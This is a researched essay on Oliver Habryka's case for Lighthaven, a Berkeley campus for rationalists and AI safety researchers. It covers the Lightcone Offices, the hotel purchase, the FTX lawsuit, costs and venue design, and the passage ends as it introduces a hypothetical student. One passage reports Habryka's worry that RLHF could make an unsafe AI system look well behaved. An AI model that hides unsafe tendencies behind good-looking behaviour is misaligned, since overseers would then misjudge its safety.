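# Oliver Habryka's Case for Lighthaven, a Campus for Rationalists and AI Safety Researchers

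## Why the team behind a website wanted a campus, 2017 to 2022

Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet in downtown Berkeley, California. Researchers and writers, many of them concerned with artificial intelligence, hold conferences and training programmes there, and a few work there for months or years. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit led by Oliver Habryka, runs the campus and the online forum LessWrong. Since 2021 Habryka has argued that a physical place can help people think better about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. His argument is a theory of change, an account of the steps by which an activity should lead to its intended result, and it needs many steps to connect running buildings to a lower chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe.

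The people Habryka has in mind come mostly from two overlapping groups. The rationality community is a group of people and organisations, centred on LessWrong, that study how to reason better, and many of its members worry about AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in both groups are longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Habryka was involved in both. He ran the first EA Global, the EA movement's main conference, and led the team that made it an annual series, so he had experience organising events as well as running a forum.

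### What the website could not do

Habryka founded the team behind "LessWrong 2.0" in 2017. He believed that the rationality community could do a lot for the long-term future and that its failing website was holding it back.

The bet on a website made particular sense for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. By Habryka's account, a newcomer in 2017 could hardly learn the field from public writing, or needed more than 200 hours to do it. The core ideas spread through conversation with a few researchers, mainly Paul Christiano and the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Habryka's team built a second site, the AI Alignment Forum, so that people could learn the ideas by reading. He estimates that by 2020, reading the best posts for some 20 to 30 hours gave many people a workable introduction to the field.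 Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that year that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

Habryka recalled in late 2024 that the team's interviews with users had increasingly pointed to two bottlenecks, finding collaborators and getting "high-quality high-bandwidth feedback". The team thought both limited intellectual progress much more than anything a new website feature could fix. In high-bandwidth feedback, a lot of information passes quickly in both directions, as when a listener can interrupt at the exact point where an argument goes wrong. A year of pandemic lockdown had just removed most of that kind of contact, and the team saw the end of lockdown as a chance to build something better than what had existed before.

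This is slightly ironic but compatible with the aim of the Alignment Forum, which was supposed to free the field from its dependence on private conversation. Reading can be enough to learn what others have worked out and still be a poor way to test one's own half-formed ideas. A more serious worry is that the interviews may be weak evidence. Habryka described them three years later, in an appeal for donations, and didn't say how many users gave each answer. Some of the interviews presumably also took place during or just after lockdown, when almost anyone would have said they missed other people's company.

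### The plan of 2021

In October 2021, Habryka announced in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* that the team had outgrown its name. He wrote that maintaining the website "no longer seems sufficient" to address what most held back efforts to improve the long-term future. By then the team was building grant-making software, which had helped distribute more than $30 million, for the Estonian philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had also helped run dozens of online events and hundreds of in-person meetups, held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it considered important for preventing extinction, and opened an office. LessWrong became one project among several, with its own team under a separate lead, and Habryka set up a "campus team" beside it.

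A reader found that phrase odd and asked whether Habryka had ever thought a website would be sufficient. In the fullest statement of his reasoning from that year, Habryka replied that the reader was partly right. He had never believed that a great LessWrong would solve existential risk in most possible futures. But he had thought that in a good number of futures his work on the site would make the difference, with everyone else also doing their part, and he had expected the online component to achieve much of this by itself. He still thought the site had improved the odds somewhat, but he now believed that much of the improvement he had hoped for would not arrive until other pieces were in place. An in-person campus with "really good high-bandwidth communication" was a big one.

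He went on to name three capacities that he thought quite important if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and some other existential risks were to go well:

- **Research and truth-seeking.** Alignment has unsolved technical problems, and a community needs to be good at finding out what is true for many other reasons too.
- **Acting well in crises.** Habryka expected something like ten more years "at least as crazy as 2020" before AGI. In some of the futures that go well, he thought, people worried about alignment are ready to make use of upheavals and avoid being wiped out by them.
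- **High-stakes negotiation.** Getting the right alignment solution into use might require people who each hold part of it to bargain over large amounts of resources, and to do so much more coherently than anyone currently can.

Habryka did not say how a campus would build each capacity. He called the list abstract and said his more concrete thoughts would take a while to write up. Readers therefore have to infer the connection, which is much stronger for research than for the other capacities. Both bottlenecks from the interviews limit research, and it's easy to see how eating lunch with a critic would ease them.

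The case that a campus would help in a crisis is mixed. People who already know and trust each other can act together faster than strangers can, and a campus helps many people get to know each other. But Habryka's test case was the COVID-19 pandemic, which emptied shared buildings everywhere. In another pandemic, the campus might well have to close, while the forum would keep running.

Negotiation looks like the weakest of the three. Some of the bargaining would presumably be among alignment researchers, and a shared campus should help with that. The rest would involve AI companies, governments and large investors, who have no reason to work on a campus for rationalists and longtermists. The campus could help with them only if it regularly hosted outsiders, but the 2021 plan was for a place where the community would gather.

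The announcement invited anyone who wanted to build a "1000-person strong campus" to get in touch, so the figure was an ambition and not a costed plan. In a reply to a reader, a member of the team said that success over the next five to ten years would include a hub of perhaps 500 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, with growing hubs of 200, 100 or 50 people in other cities.

That reader had objected to the location. He wrote that a friend wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated, mainly because every organisation he might join would require him to move to the Bay Area, away from his partner, home and family. The reader said the organisations there all competed for the same people and complained of a talent shortage, while New York, London, Seattle and Austin were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. The team member agreed that such people existed and said he would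 love to build campuses elsewhere, but pointed to a chicken-and-egg problem. An office needs organisations to fill it, and the Bay Area already had several. This is a sensible reason for starting in Berkeley, but it also means that the first campus would mostly serve people who had already moved there, who presumably had less trouble finding collaborators than the people in New York did.

### The Lightcone Offices

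The first test of the idea, the Lightcone Offices, had opened two months before the announcement. The offices were a free shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related causes, and they ran from August 2021 to March 2023. Most of what is publicly known about them comes from *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), which combines a short introduction with internal messages by Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace. The team wanted to find out quickly whether people wanted an office, so it began in a WeWork, a building of offices rented on flexible terms, and had the workspace running in three weeks.

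The team estimated that 500 to 600 people used the Offices in all, though 200 to 300 of these were guests, party-goers and others missing from the keycard records. Lightcone later said that a hundred or more people had more or less permanent access. Three organisations had their main office there: FAR, which does technical research on AI safety; AI Impacts, which studies how AI is likely to develop; and the start-up Encultured. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors, also brought participants to the Offices for about two and a half months at a time.

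The Offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 in food and drink, and about $5,000 in contractors. With the team's guess of $75,000 a year for its own staff time, the total was roughly $1.4 million a year, or a little over $2 million for the whole life of the Offices if monthly costs stayed the same. Habryka put Lightcone's average spending from 2020 to early 2023 at around $2.3 million a year, excluding construction at the later campus, so the Offices were a major commitment for an organisation that had recently been a website team. Lightcone may have spent more on space, because the monthly figures seem to leave out its "Lighthouse system" of at least two leased sites.

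The team estimated that it paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, first because it was in a hurry and then because, for about a year, it wanted to be able to leave at two months' notice while it looked for a permanent home. By that estimate, a conventional lease would have cost about $47,000 a month. The total cost was around $1,100 a month for each of a hundred regular members, which is not extravagant for a desk and meals in Berkeley.

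Admission was harder to get right than rent. Pace said Lightcone let in people whose work on existential risk the team respected or was excited about, as well as people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, for example because their research was widely read or a major funder backed them. It kept out people who lacked basic social skills, whom many others found frightening, or who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or by sexual assault. Pace was unhappy that good standing had dominated his choices during the last year, because he doubted that many of the people who qualified that way had done great work or cared much about ethics. Habryka had given in to strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and in October 2022 he thought this was "probably a terrible mistake".

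These admissions matter for the theory of change. If a campus works by putting people in contact, its success depends almost entirely on which people it brings together, and the Offices chose many of theirs by reputation. The Offices showed that there was demand, although free desks and free food would attract people in most cities. They provided weaker evidence that proximity produces collaboration. Pace thought that few new projects had come out of the space except between people who already had a long history together. That is one person's impression, but it concerns the same bottleneck identified in the user interviews.

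### Buying the Rose Garden Inn

The team found a permanent home in the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel that Lightcone bought for $16.5 million. Lightcone at first planned to move the Offices there, but dropped the plan in January 2023 as its leaders came to doubt the community they were serving.

Much of the public detail about the purchase comes from a lawsuit. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to EA causes, went bankrupt in November 2022, and its estate later tried to recover money from organisations that had received it. PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate filed its complaint on 13 May 2024, as case 24-50066 within the main bankruptcy, 22-11068. The defendants include Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, and the Center for Applied Rationality,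 a nonprofit through which, according to the estate, FTX money reached Lightcone. The estate sued partly for "fraudulent transfer", a claim that need not accuse the recipient of fraud, since bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments even from people who took them in good faith.

According to the complaint, Lightcone Rose Garden closed the purchase around 4 November 2022 with a $20 million loan from Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company. Slimrock's owner is Tallinn, who made his fortune as one of the creators of Skype and for whom Lightcone was already building grant software. The loan covered the full price and left $3.5 million for renovation and repairs. In return, Slimrock received a deed of trust, which lets a lender take the property if the borrower fails to repay, and an assignment of rents, which gives the lender a claim on the property's income. The forum question *Who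 is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* (2023) reports an entry in the county's property records that matches these terms, and adds that Slimrock was on FTX's list of creditors.

Lightcone's company bought the hotel entirely with borrowed money. Habryka has since said that a company of Tallinn's owns "100% of the equity" in Lighthaven, though he called the details a bit messy. In practice, Lightcone runs the campus for as long as its lender is satisfied.

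Habryka has put the cost of the renovation at about $6 million and, in an earlier account, at $7 million to $8 million. The higher figure includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring property, and without it the two roughly agree. Tallinn's loan covered $3.5 million of the total, and most of the rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on existential risk.

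The FTX estate and Habryka disagreed about how much FTX contributed. The estate alleged that the FTX Foundation sent two payments of $500,000, in July and August 2022, as a deposit on the hotel, and that its records showed no repayment. It also said it believed, without tracing the money, that a material part of a $1.5 million grant for Lightcone's general support went into buying and renovating the property. Habryka replied that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven. He said the deposit had been due back just as FTX collapsed, and the escrow company holding it could not reach anyone there to take it. Tallinn's loan was large enough for Lightcone to pay the full price without FTX's deposit, which fits Habryka's account but doesn't show where the general grant went. Lightcone eventually settled and returned about half of what FTX had given it.

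FTX's influence on the plan is clearer than how much of it FTX paid for. Habryka says that FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, and that he therefore never designed the campus to cover its own costs. Even so, the hotel was small for the thousand people envisaged in 2021, who would have had 30 square feet each in its 30,000 square feet. Lightcone had bought a place where a few dozen people might work and several hundred might visit, on the assumption that generous donors would cover the yearly loss. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, one week after the sale closed.

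## How the reasoning changed after FTX collapsed, 2022 to 2023

FTX's bankruptcy took away money that Habryka had been counting on to run a campus at a loss. It also strengthened his existing doubt about whether to build one at all. When he explained in January 2023 why the Lightcone Offices would close, he said their value had depended on the EA, rationality and AI alignment communities being "roughly on track" to solve the world's most important problems. If they were, he said, fixing the communities' own problems and "pouring gas into this existing engine" was one of the most valuable things anyone could do.

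The 2021 plan also assumed that the world would be better off if these researchers worked faster, though Habryka hadn't spelled that out then. The team had learned from its user interviews what slowed researchers down, but not whether that assumption was true.

### Doubts before FTX

Habryka says he wrote a long list of worries in October 2022, a month before FTX filed for bankruptcy. He later published the list in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, and no item on it mentions FTX.

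Several items concern the research the Offices supported. Habryka thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, would make most futures worse. It could make an unsafe system look well behaved, so people would worry less, and it would lead to products that drew more money into AI. He found much alignment research suspiciously hard to tell apart from research that simply makes AI more capable. He also thought people worried about AGI had produced a very substantial share of the progress towards it. If so, an office that makes them more productive could bring the danger closer.

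Habryka also suspected that a large fraction of alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field "seem legit". Readers disputed this in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. One estimated the share at 10 to 20 percent. A DeepMind researcher agreed that some of DeepMind's work had that aim, and defended it, but thought it "pretty wild" to describe all of it that way. They disagreed partly about whom to count, since Habryka included people at AI companies whom others would leave out.

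Habryka also thought Berkeley's inner circles had become much worse since the Offices and Constellation, another large shared workspace, had opened. Although he was well connected, he still worried about being left out. He feared that by founding the Offices he had entrenched a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he valued, and he regretted giving in to pressure to keep out awkward people. Influential people were also asking him to take down LessWrong posts, including one about how seriously OpenAI took alignment, without first arguing against the posts in public.

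Many alignment researchers had told Habryka they thought better once they got away from Berkeley, though he didn't know whether their work had improved. When a reader asked why this might be, he blamed a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to be taken seriously. The researchers' reports are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the theory of change, because a campus in Berkeley puts people closer to that hierarchy.

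Habryka concluded that much of the work to build up these communities, including his own, might be doing net harm. He added that he might just be feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional, and finding clever reasons to dislike it. Lightcone completed its purchase of the hotel within weeks of his writing this.

### Closing the Offices

In February 2023, Habryka said on The Filan Cabinet, Daniel Filan's podcast, that FTX was an outlier in scale but otherwise fairly typical of how the wider community related to honesty. He said he had left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism after a year and a half of depression, having watched people there act deceptively while colleagues hardly reacted. Filan doubted that FTX counted as an EA organisation, since its main business was letting people trade. Habryka replied that it had also run a large grant-making fund, and that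 its founder could decide what the fund paid for.

A reader of the closing announcement asked how an office could contribute to a disaster like FTX. One of Habryka's colleagues described a charismatic person with terrible ethics who gets in because he has good standing among effective altruists, recruits talented people there who expect to do good, and uses them for something corrupt. The colleague thought that if the Offices had existed five years earlier, Bankman-Fried could have got a desk just by asking. The story is plausible and follows directly from choosing members by reputation. It doesn't show that offices make such cases more common, because Bankman-Fried found his recruits without one.

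The team announced on 26 January 2023 that the Offices would close, with 24 March as the last day. Habryka wanted a clean break, so the Offices would not move into the hotel. He thought his work was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the effort and money Lightcone was spending to "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us". He also expected that in many futures, maybe most, he would return to this work with new conviction.

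Cost had little to do with moving on from the Offices, since the same colleague expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. He said his own main reason was that the team could do something greater with its time. He thought Habryka had a different kind of reason, because Habryka was asking whether the Offices helped at all.

A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* objected that the idea that the whole community might be doing harm was "a hell of a take" to bury in a post about offices. Another said that the organisations based there had found money from the same funders for a new office within weeks. If so, closing the Offices relieved Habryka of responsibility for the work without stopping much of it.

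### Pace's reasons

Ben Pace agreed with the decision and shared many of the doubts about the community. He also had practical complaints about offices. He found them hard to experiment with because, once Lightcone had promised people desks, it mostly had to provide them and not interfere. That left little room to try new ways of raising the standard of argument or starting projects. He also thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a space, and ideally half, to understand it, which was difficult with two sites.

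Pace thought Lightcone had given people a lot of support but done little to build a shared culture with them. For example, he would rather have first met the SERI MATS participants at a four-day workshop and then invested in the best few. Members didn't invest much in each other either. Pace named some exceptions, including a series of maths talks and a group of researchers working on "shard theory", an account of how trained systems come to have values. But in general he saw few of the songs, in-jokes and stories that he takes as signs of people putting their hearts into a place.

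His remark that new collaborations arose mostly between people with a long history matters most for the campus. It suggests that putting people near each other isn't enough, since strangers who shared lunch for 18 months started few projects together. Old friends might well have worked together anyway, so the Offices don't deserve much credit for those collaborations. The strangers seem to have lacked trust or a shared way of thinking, which eating lunch together builds slowly if at all. Alternatively, 18 months may have been too short, or the Offices may have admitted the wrong strangers.

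Learning may depend less on existing relationships than collaboration does. One SERI MATS participant reported in the comments that talking with other alignment researchers at the Offices had made him learn more than three times as fast as before. His estimate was subjective, he was grateful for the Offices, and he was comparing them with having no alignment researchers around at all. Still, his experience suggests that proximity helps newcomers learn a field even when it doesn't lead to new teams.

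### The case for keeping the hotel

In the February interview, transcribed as *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka*, Habryka said he didn't yet know what Lightcone's hotel would become. He said selling it would cost around $2 million in fees and expected losses, take about a year of one person's time, and be very hard to reverse. But if he kept it and changed his mind, he could recreate something like the Offices in three months. So he was inclined to keep the hotel and experiment, running events almost every weekend as a "petri dish" for finding a culture worth growing. The Offices had invited 200 people in the first week, but he now imagined adding perhaps one regular a month.

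In the same interview he regretted how far the community had centralised in Berkeley. He wished for many small groups of 10 to 20 people, each with its own money and opinions. One large campus in Berkeley is a strange way to pursue that goal, unless it mostly hosts groups that live and are funded elsewhere.

By June 2023 he had a more definite case. Habryka, in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, asked donors for $3 million to $6 million, and when a reader asked why Lightcone needed a hotel, he gave three reasons for his continued excitement:

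- **Mentoring.** He still thought that getting people oriented in AI alignment was a serious bottleneck, and that it went much better with peers and experienced mentors in the room.
- **A separate culture.** After FTX he wanted a community that bad actors could less easily exploit, and that was less prone to adopt views because they were respectable. He thought owning a place would help a great deal.
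- **Short visits beside long stays.** Many people would pass through for events, and Lightcone would invite a small number of them to work there for longer.

Experience at the Offices supports the mentoring argument best, though the evidence is thin. Combining events with offices answers Pace's complaint about selection, because Lightcone can watch people think for a weekend before offering them a desk. The argument about culture is more speculative. Owning a building lets Lightcone decide who comes in, but it had that power at the Offices too. Pace had explained that the team was trying to serve the EA community there, and so could not decide on its own who belonged to that community. Lightcone needed to be willing to refuse people, which did not require owning a building.

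Pace gave more practical reasons for owning. The team could cover every wall in whiteboards without asking anyone, or turn a four-person office into a bedroom in an afternoon. This meant it could convert whole buildings from housing to conference space within days. At the previous office, fire rules had prohibited even a fully dark nap room. An earlier attempt to rent elsewhere had failed when the landlord revealed at the last minute that the lift would be out of use for two months, and refused to negotiate. Pace also valued the site's beauty and its five separate buildings, which could host different groups at once.

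### What the hotel would cost

Habryka estimated the yearly cost of the hotel at about $1.15 million. His assumptions, combined with the terms of the loan, give roughly this:

| Item | Working | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | 5% of a $20 million loan | $1,000,000 |
| Appreciation | 5% of a property worth $19 million | −$950,000 |
| Construction that did not raise the property's value | $3.5 million over 7 years | $500,000 |
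| Upkeep and maintenance | | $700,000 |
| Total | | $1,250,000 |

The total is slightly above Habryka's, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. Appreciation matters most, since his $1.15 million would become about $2.1 million if the property's price stayed flat. Appreciation also provides no cash for interest and upkeep, which is why Habryka asked donors for about $1.7 million to cover them. Lightcone may not even receive the gain, since he later said that a company of Tallinn's owns all the equity. Upkeep was also uncertain. In an EA Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, Habryka had expected it to be around $500,000 a year.

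He compared his estimate with the $1.2 million a year that Lightcone had paid for two floors of a WeWork in summer 2022. Those floors had 14,000 square feet, at about $86 per square foot. The hotel had 20,000 square feet indoors, at about $58 per square foot, and the same amount of usable space outdoors.

A commenter who had recently looked for offices in Berkeley objected that WeWork charges a large premium for short, serviced leases. He had seen ordinary space listed at $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot a month, or $780,000 to $900,000 a year for 20,000 square feet. Habryka agreed that the comparison was reasonable but pointed out that his own figure included utilities and servicing. On these numbers, the hotel costs perhaps $250,000 to $370,000 a year more than a bare lease. If people use the bedrooms, the garden and the freedom to knock down walls, they could be worth the extra money.

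A bigger problem with both comparisons is that Lightcone had just decided to stop running a large office. The reader who had asked about the hotel pointed out that without it, most programmes would hire hotels when they needed them. The reader guessed that the better venue was not worth the money and the year or more of the team's attention that went into buying and renovating it. Nobody in the exchange quantified the benefit of the better venue.

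Habryka also acknowledged that Tallinn was earning 5% on money that had probably been making him 10% to 20% a year elsewhere. On $20 million, the difference is $1 million to $3 million a year, which Tallinn might otherwise have given away. Habryka guessed that the benefit of moving some of Tallinn's wealth out of crypto and technology outweighed this lost income, but admitted that the loss could easily dominate the whole calculation.

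### The bill from FTX

The June budget also set aside between $0 and $4 million for FTX's creditors. Lightcone had received about $4 million in FTX grants during 2022. Habryka said it had spent almost all of that by the time of the collapse, mostly on the Offices and the two forums. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* puts the estate's claim at $4.9 million.

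According to the FTX estate, Lightcone's side ignored its messages for months. Habryka confirmed that he left some unanswered during the months he spent choosing a lawyer. Every lawyer he interviewed advised him to wait, and he later thought the advice was "kind of a mistake". He offered to settle for about $700,000 to $900,000, but the estate refused. The estate sued in May 2024, and in June the two sides agreed to give the defendants more time to answer, according to PacerMonitor.

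Lightcone eventually returned half of FTX's money and spent a sum equal to another 15% of it on legal fees. Tallinn and an associated fund contributed $1.7 million to the settlement, partly as an advance. In exchange, Tallinn would pay only half of any future grants recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTX estate started repaying customers in February 2025, with a first distribution of $1.2 billion.

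### Whether Lighthaven is the Offices again

In early 2025, a reader of the closing announcement asked whether Habryka had decided that the community was fine after all. He had thought the Offices might be harmful, but two years later he was raising money for what looked like a more polished version of the same thing.

Habryka answered that Lighthaven and the Offices work quite differently. Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides, which he said makes the social dynamics much less "weird and sycophantic". It mostly hosts programmes and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, whereas more than a hundred people had standing access to the Offices. He felt good about supporting all of Lighthaven's residents, but thought that doing the same for everyone at the Offices would probably do more harm than good. He also described Lighthaven as more curated and less insular,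 with large events that bring in people from neighbouring communities.

Pace added that the team had come to regret the ecosystem its first attempt invested in, but had never concluded that physical places were unimportant. He quoted his January 2023 proposal for "an ongoing festival" of events and workshops, perhaps with a small office for independent alignment researchers, and said Lighthaven had turned out close to it.

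These differences are real, but Lightcone also had a financial reason to charge. In June 2023 Habryka had said that Lightcone would rent out the hotel more if donations fell short. Charging also affects who comes. Paying guests have less reason to flatter the host, but the groups most able to pay are often those in good standing with large funders, and Pace had regretted relying on that standing at the Offices.

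In November 2024 Habryka wrote that he expected the community's bad effects to be "of comparable magnitude to the positive effects, with unclear overall sign". If that is right, a campus that makes everything the community does 10% more effective adds roughly as much harm as good. Habryka argues that Lightcone has substantially reduced the bad effects, so its own work can be worth funding even if the community as a whole is not. For Lighthaven, that means nearly all the value has to come from choosing people and events that are better than the community's average. That seems achievable with a dozen or so residents whom Lightcone knows well, but it is much harder with the hundreds of people who come to a paid conference, because the conference's organisers choose most of them.

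## How the campus is meant to improve thinking: the plan of 2023 and 2024

By November 2024 Habryka had a plan that treated those paid conferences as a way to find people. The plan, which he set out in an appeal for donations, has two steps. First, Lightcone uses the campus to improve the events and fellowships it hosts, to make possible good ones that otherwise wouldn't happen, or to save their organisers time and money. Second, it picks the best of the people who come and builds a lasting community of residents, researchers and regulars from them.

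The steps depend on each other. In a podcast interview a few weeks later, Habryka said he had stopped believing that a working intellectual culture would appear by itself wherever someone adopted the rationalist or EA label. He thought Lightcone had to build one slowly. But he also had a whole hotel and did not want 95% of it to sit empty. Events fill the rooms, bring in money, and let Lightcone meet hundreds of candidates. He admitted that his reasons for expecting so much from a place were hard to communicate, so he used the seating as a case study.

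### Nooks

Lighthaven has many nooks, which are small, partly private seating areas, both indoors and in the gardens. Habryka wants people to talk in relaxed groups of two to six, out of earshot of other groups but still easy to find. A nook comfortably fits about eight people at most, so a group that grows beyond that tends to split. At an ordinary conference, people mostly talk standing in hallways, where nothing limits the size of a group, and Habryka says conversations there often grow to 20 or more people.

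Simple arithmetic supports Habryka's argument for small groups. In an hour, each person can speak for 12 minutes in a group of five, but only three minutes in a group of 20. If 200 people split into groups of five, 40 can talk at once, compared with 10 in groups of 20. Someone with a half-formed idea is also far more likely to hear what is wrong with it in a small group. LessWrong's users had told the team they lacked this kind of feedback.

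Part of the design comes from the retreat the team held in 2021, at a ranch with five buildings around a large field. Guests sat on the porches or on couches in the middle, in plain sight but too far apart to overhear each other. Habryka calls this principle "privacy with mutual visibility". He describes walking towards two people in conversation and judging from 10 or 15 metres away whether they were opening up to him or staying focused on each other. About 60% of the time he left them alone. This took 15 to 20 seconds and interrupted nobody, whereas in a venue with closed booths he would have had to knock.

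But the retreat had advantages besides its porches. The team capped sessions at nine or ten people. Anyone who wanted to lead one had to write a memo of at least two pages, which everybody read in silence for ten minutes before asking questions, a practice Habryka had taken from Amazon. At the opening, staff acted out several ways to answer someone who asks to join a conversation, such as telling them to listen quietly for the first 20 minutes. The team had also chosen every guest. Habryka changed the rules, the guest list and the architecture all at once, so we can't tell from his good experience there how much the architecture contributed. Organisers who rent Lighthaven get the architecture, but they may not use similar rules or choose every guest.

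Habryka discussed the venue with Patrick McKenzie in *Bits and bricks*, an October 2025 episode of McKenzie's podcast about infrastructure. Habryka finds it absurd that people praise the "hallway track", the unplanned conversation between sessions, as the best part of a conference while organisers keep leaving it in the hallway. His advice is to "make your whole conference the hallway" and use talks mainly to persuade people to come.

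Habryka thinks other venues have not copied this design because the person who books a venue is often a junior employee, perhaps five levels below the executive who decided to hold the conference. That person needs a venue they can describe in three pictures, say one rectangle for 400 people and another for 200, and would take a personal risk by proposing five odd houses around a courtyard. McKenzie, who has held events himself, added that the whole plan for an annual conference depends on the venue, so changing it means redoing the catering and much else. This plausibly explains why the market undersupplies such places. It also implies that Lighthaven's customers will mostly be small organisations whose leaders choose the venue themselves, as many AI safety groups are.

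Habryka credits much of the design to Christopher Alexander, an architect whose book *A Pattern Language* (1977) offers solutions to 253 recurring design problems, from the layout of regions to window seats. Previous owners also shaped the building. Habryka guesses that about half the rooms exist because somebody walled in a porch, built a new porch outside it, and later repeated the process. He calls the result "fractal", and hardly any two corners are alike. Lightcone kept largely to repairs during the renovation to avoid waiting for city permits, though Habryka says he would have liked to make huge changes. Another group could therefore probably not copy Lighthaven by following Alexander's book alone, because it would also need to find a similarly strange building.

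### Whether meetings lead to collaborations

The theory of change requires good conversation at conferences to lead to work. The closest experimental evidence comes from medicine. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) studied researchers at Harvard Medical School. The school and its 17 affiliated hospitals and institutes employ about 11,000 faculty, according to the World Bank's blog. During a competition for the school's $50,000 pilot grants for early-stage research, the experimenters randomly assigned people to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Being in the same session raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%.

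Random assignment makes this much better evidence than memories of a good conference, because people who seek each other out might have worked together anyway. The experiment also supports one of Habryka's less obvious premises, since these researchers already shared an institution and a city but still had trouble finding collaborators.

In absolute terms the effect is tiny, about one extra joint application for every 830 pairs who met. A hundred regular members of the Lightcone Offices would make 4,950 possible pairs, and at the Harvard rates, contact would have raised their number of joint projects from about eight to about 14. Ben Pace could have watched those six extra projects appear over 18 months and fairly said that not much had come of putting strangers together. The Harvard rates may not transfer to a Berkeley office, but the calculation shows that a large relative effect can be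 hard for the people running the place to notice.

The experiment is only limited evidence, for a few reasons. The sessions were structured, so they resemble a workshop more than a chance meeting in a garden. Money was available to anyone who teamed up. A joint grant application also doesn't show that the applicants discovered anything, let alone that they think better.

Boudreau and colleagues also found larger effects among people in the same specialisation, which favours a focused alignment workshop over a festival of bloggers, at least if Lightcone's aim is new research teams. They estimated that the 90-minute meeting had about 30% of the effect of working in the same hospital and clinical area. Where people worked wasn't randomised, and people in the same clinic have plenty of other reasons to collaborate. Still, the result is impressive for a single meeting compared with years of shared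 work, and it suggests both that weekends are worth hosting and that longer stays add something.

### River and shore

For the second step Habryka uses the image of a river and its shore. Visitors flow through the campus quickly and keep changing, and the people who stay settle along the edge like sediment. He wants people at Lighthaven on four timescales:

- a weekend, for people attending an event
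- several weeks, for fellows on a programme
- several months, for visiting fellows
- several years, for permanent researchers, groups and organisations

Each group should supply people for the next. Someone who stands out at a conference might apply to a fellowship, then visit for a season, then stay.

In November 2024 Lightcone was concentrating on activities lasting a weekend or a week. It permanently supported only six people on the campus: John Wentworth, David Lorell, Adam Scholl, Aysja Johnson, Gene Smith and Ben Korpan. Wentworth is an alignment researcher who works on the theory of agents, and Smith writes about genetic engineering, so the group's work was not confined to AI. Habryka estimated that the wider close-knit group of researchers, writers and entrepreneurs around the campus numbered 15 to 20.

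He said he would be disappointed if it stayed at that size forever, unless Lightcone found something more important to do. In that case he would be "totally fine" with having built a great conference centre that helps people he cares about and pays for his other projects. This is a sensible fallback, but it makes the plan harder to judge, because Lighthaven could count as a success without ever growing a shore, for reasons that have little to do with the original argument.

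The most ambitious version of the plan was an institute. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied the largest questions about humanity's prospects, closed in April 2024 after the university froze its hiring and blocked its fundraising. Habryka considers it one of the best intellectual institutions in history. With FHI gone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moving from research to advocacy, he saw no place left where people could get operational support and think together, closely and open-endedly, about the future. He began to talk half jokingly about creating an "FHI of the West".

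The FTX lawsuit delayed the plan because it made Lightcone a bad legal home for anything new. Habryka considered launching the institute in one big push but decided to grow it slowly. When he asked for donations again in December 2025, the plan was no longer on his list, and a reader asked what had happened to it. Habryka replied that he was still thinking about it, but that "FHI of the West" was "probably the wrong framing" and he didn't yet know how to describe what excited him. Another reader thought it was already happening piecemeal, since several scholars lived at Lighthaven and some writers had visited as a first step towards moving to the Bay Area.

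The second reader may well be right about the residents, but FHI also had its own research agenda and directed people to work on it. Lightcone has so far supported its residents without saying what they should find out together, so the campus does not yet have an institute like FHI.

### From reader to contributor

Habryka connects the campus to LessWrong through what he calls the growth loop of the rationality community. People discover its ideas through popular posts or through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A few of them eventually write things that attract new readers. Habryka thinks reaching that point usually takes three to four years of meeting people, talking with friends and coming to understand the ideas. Lighthaven is one of the places where people can do this.

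He therefore wants people to judge the campus in large part by whether research and writing improve on LessWrong and elsewhere. He calls this a poor approximation of its total effect, since much good work never becomes a blog post. But if he saw no improvement at all on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, he would think something had gone "quite wrong". In November 2024 he thought it would take another two to three years to know, so it is only now becoming possible to judge.

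To see how much the chain requires, imagine a physics student in Toronto who comes across LessWrong in early 2025. Call her Anna.

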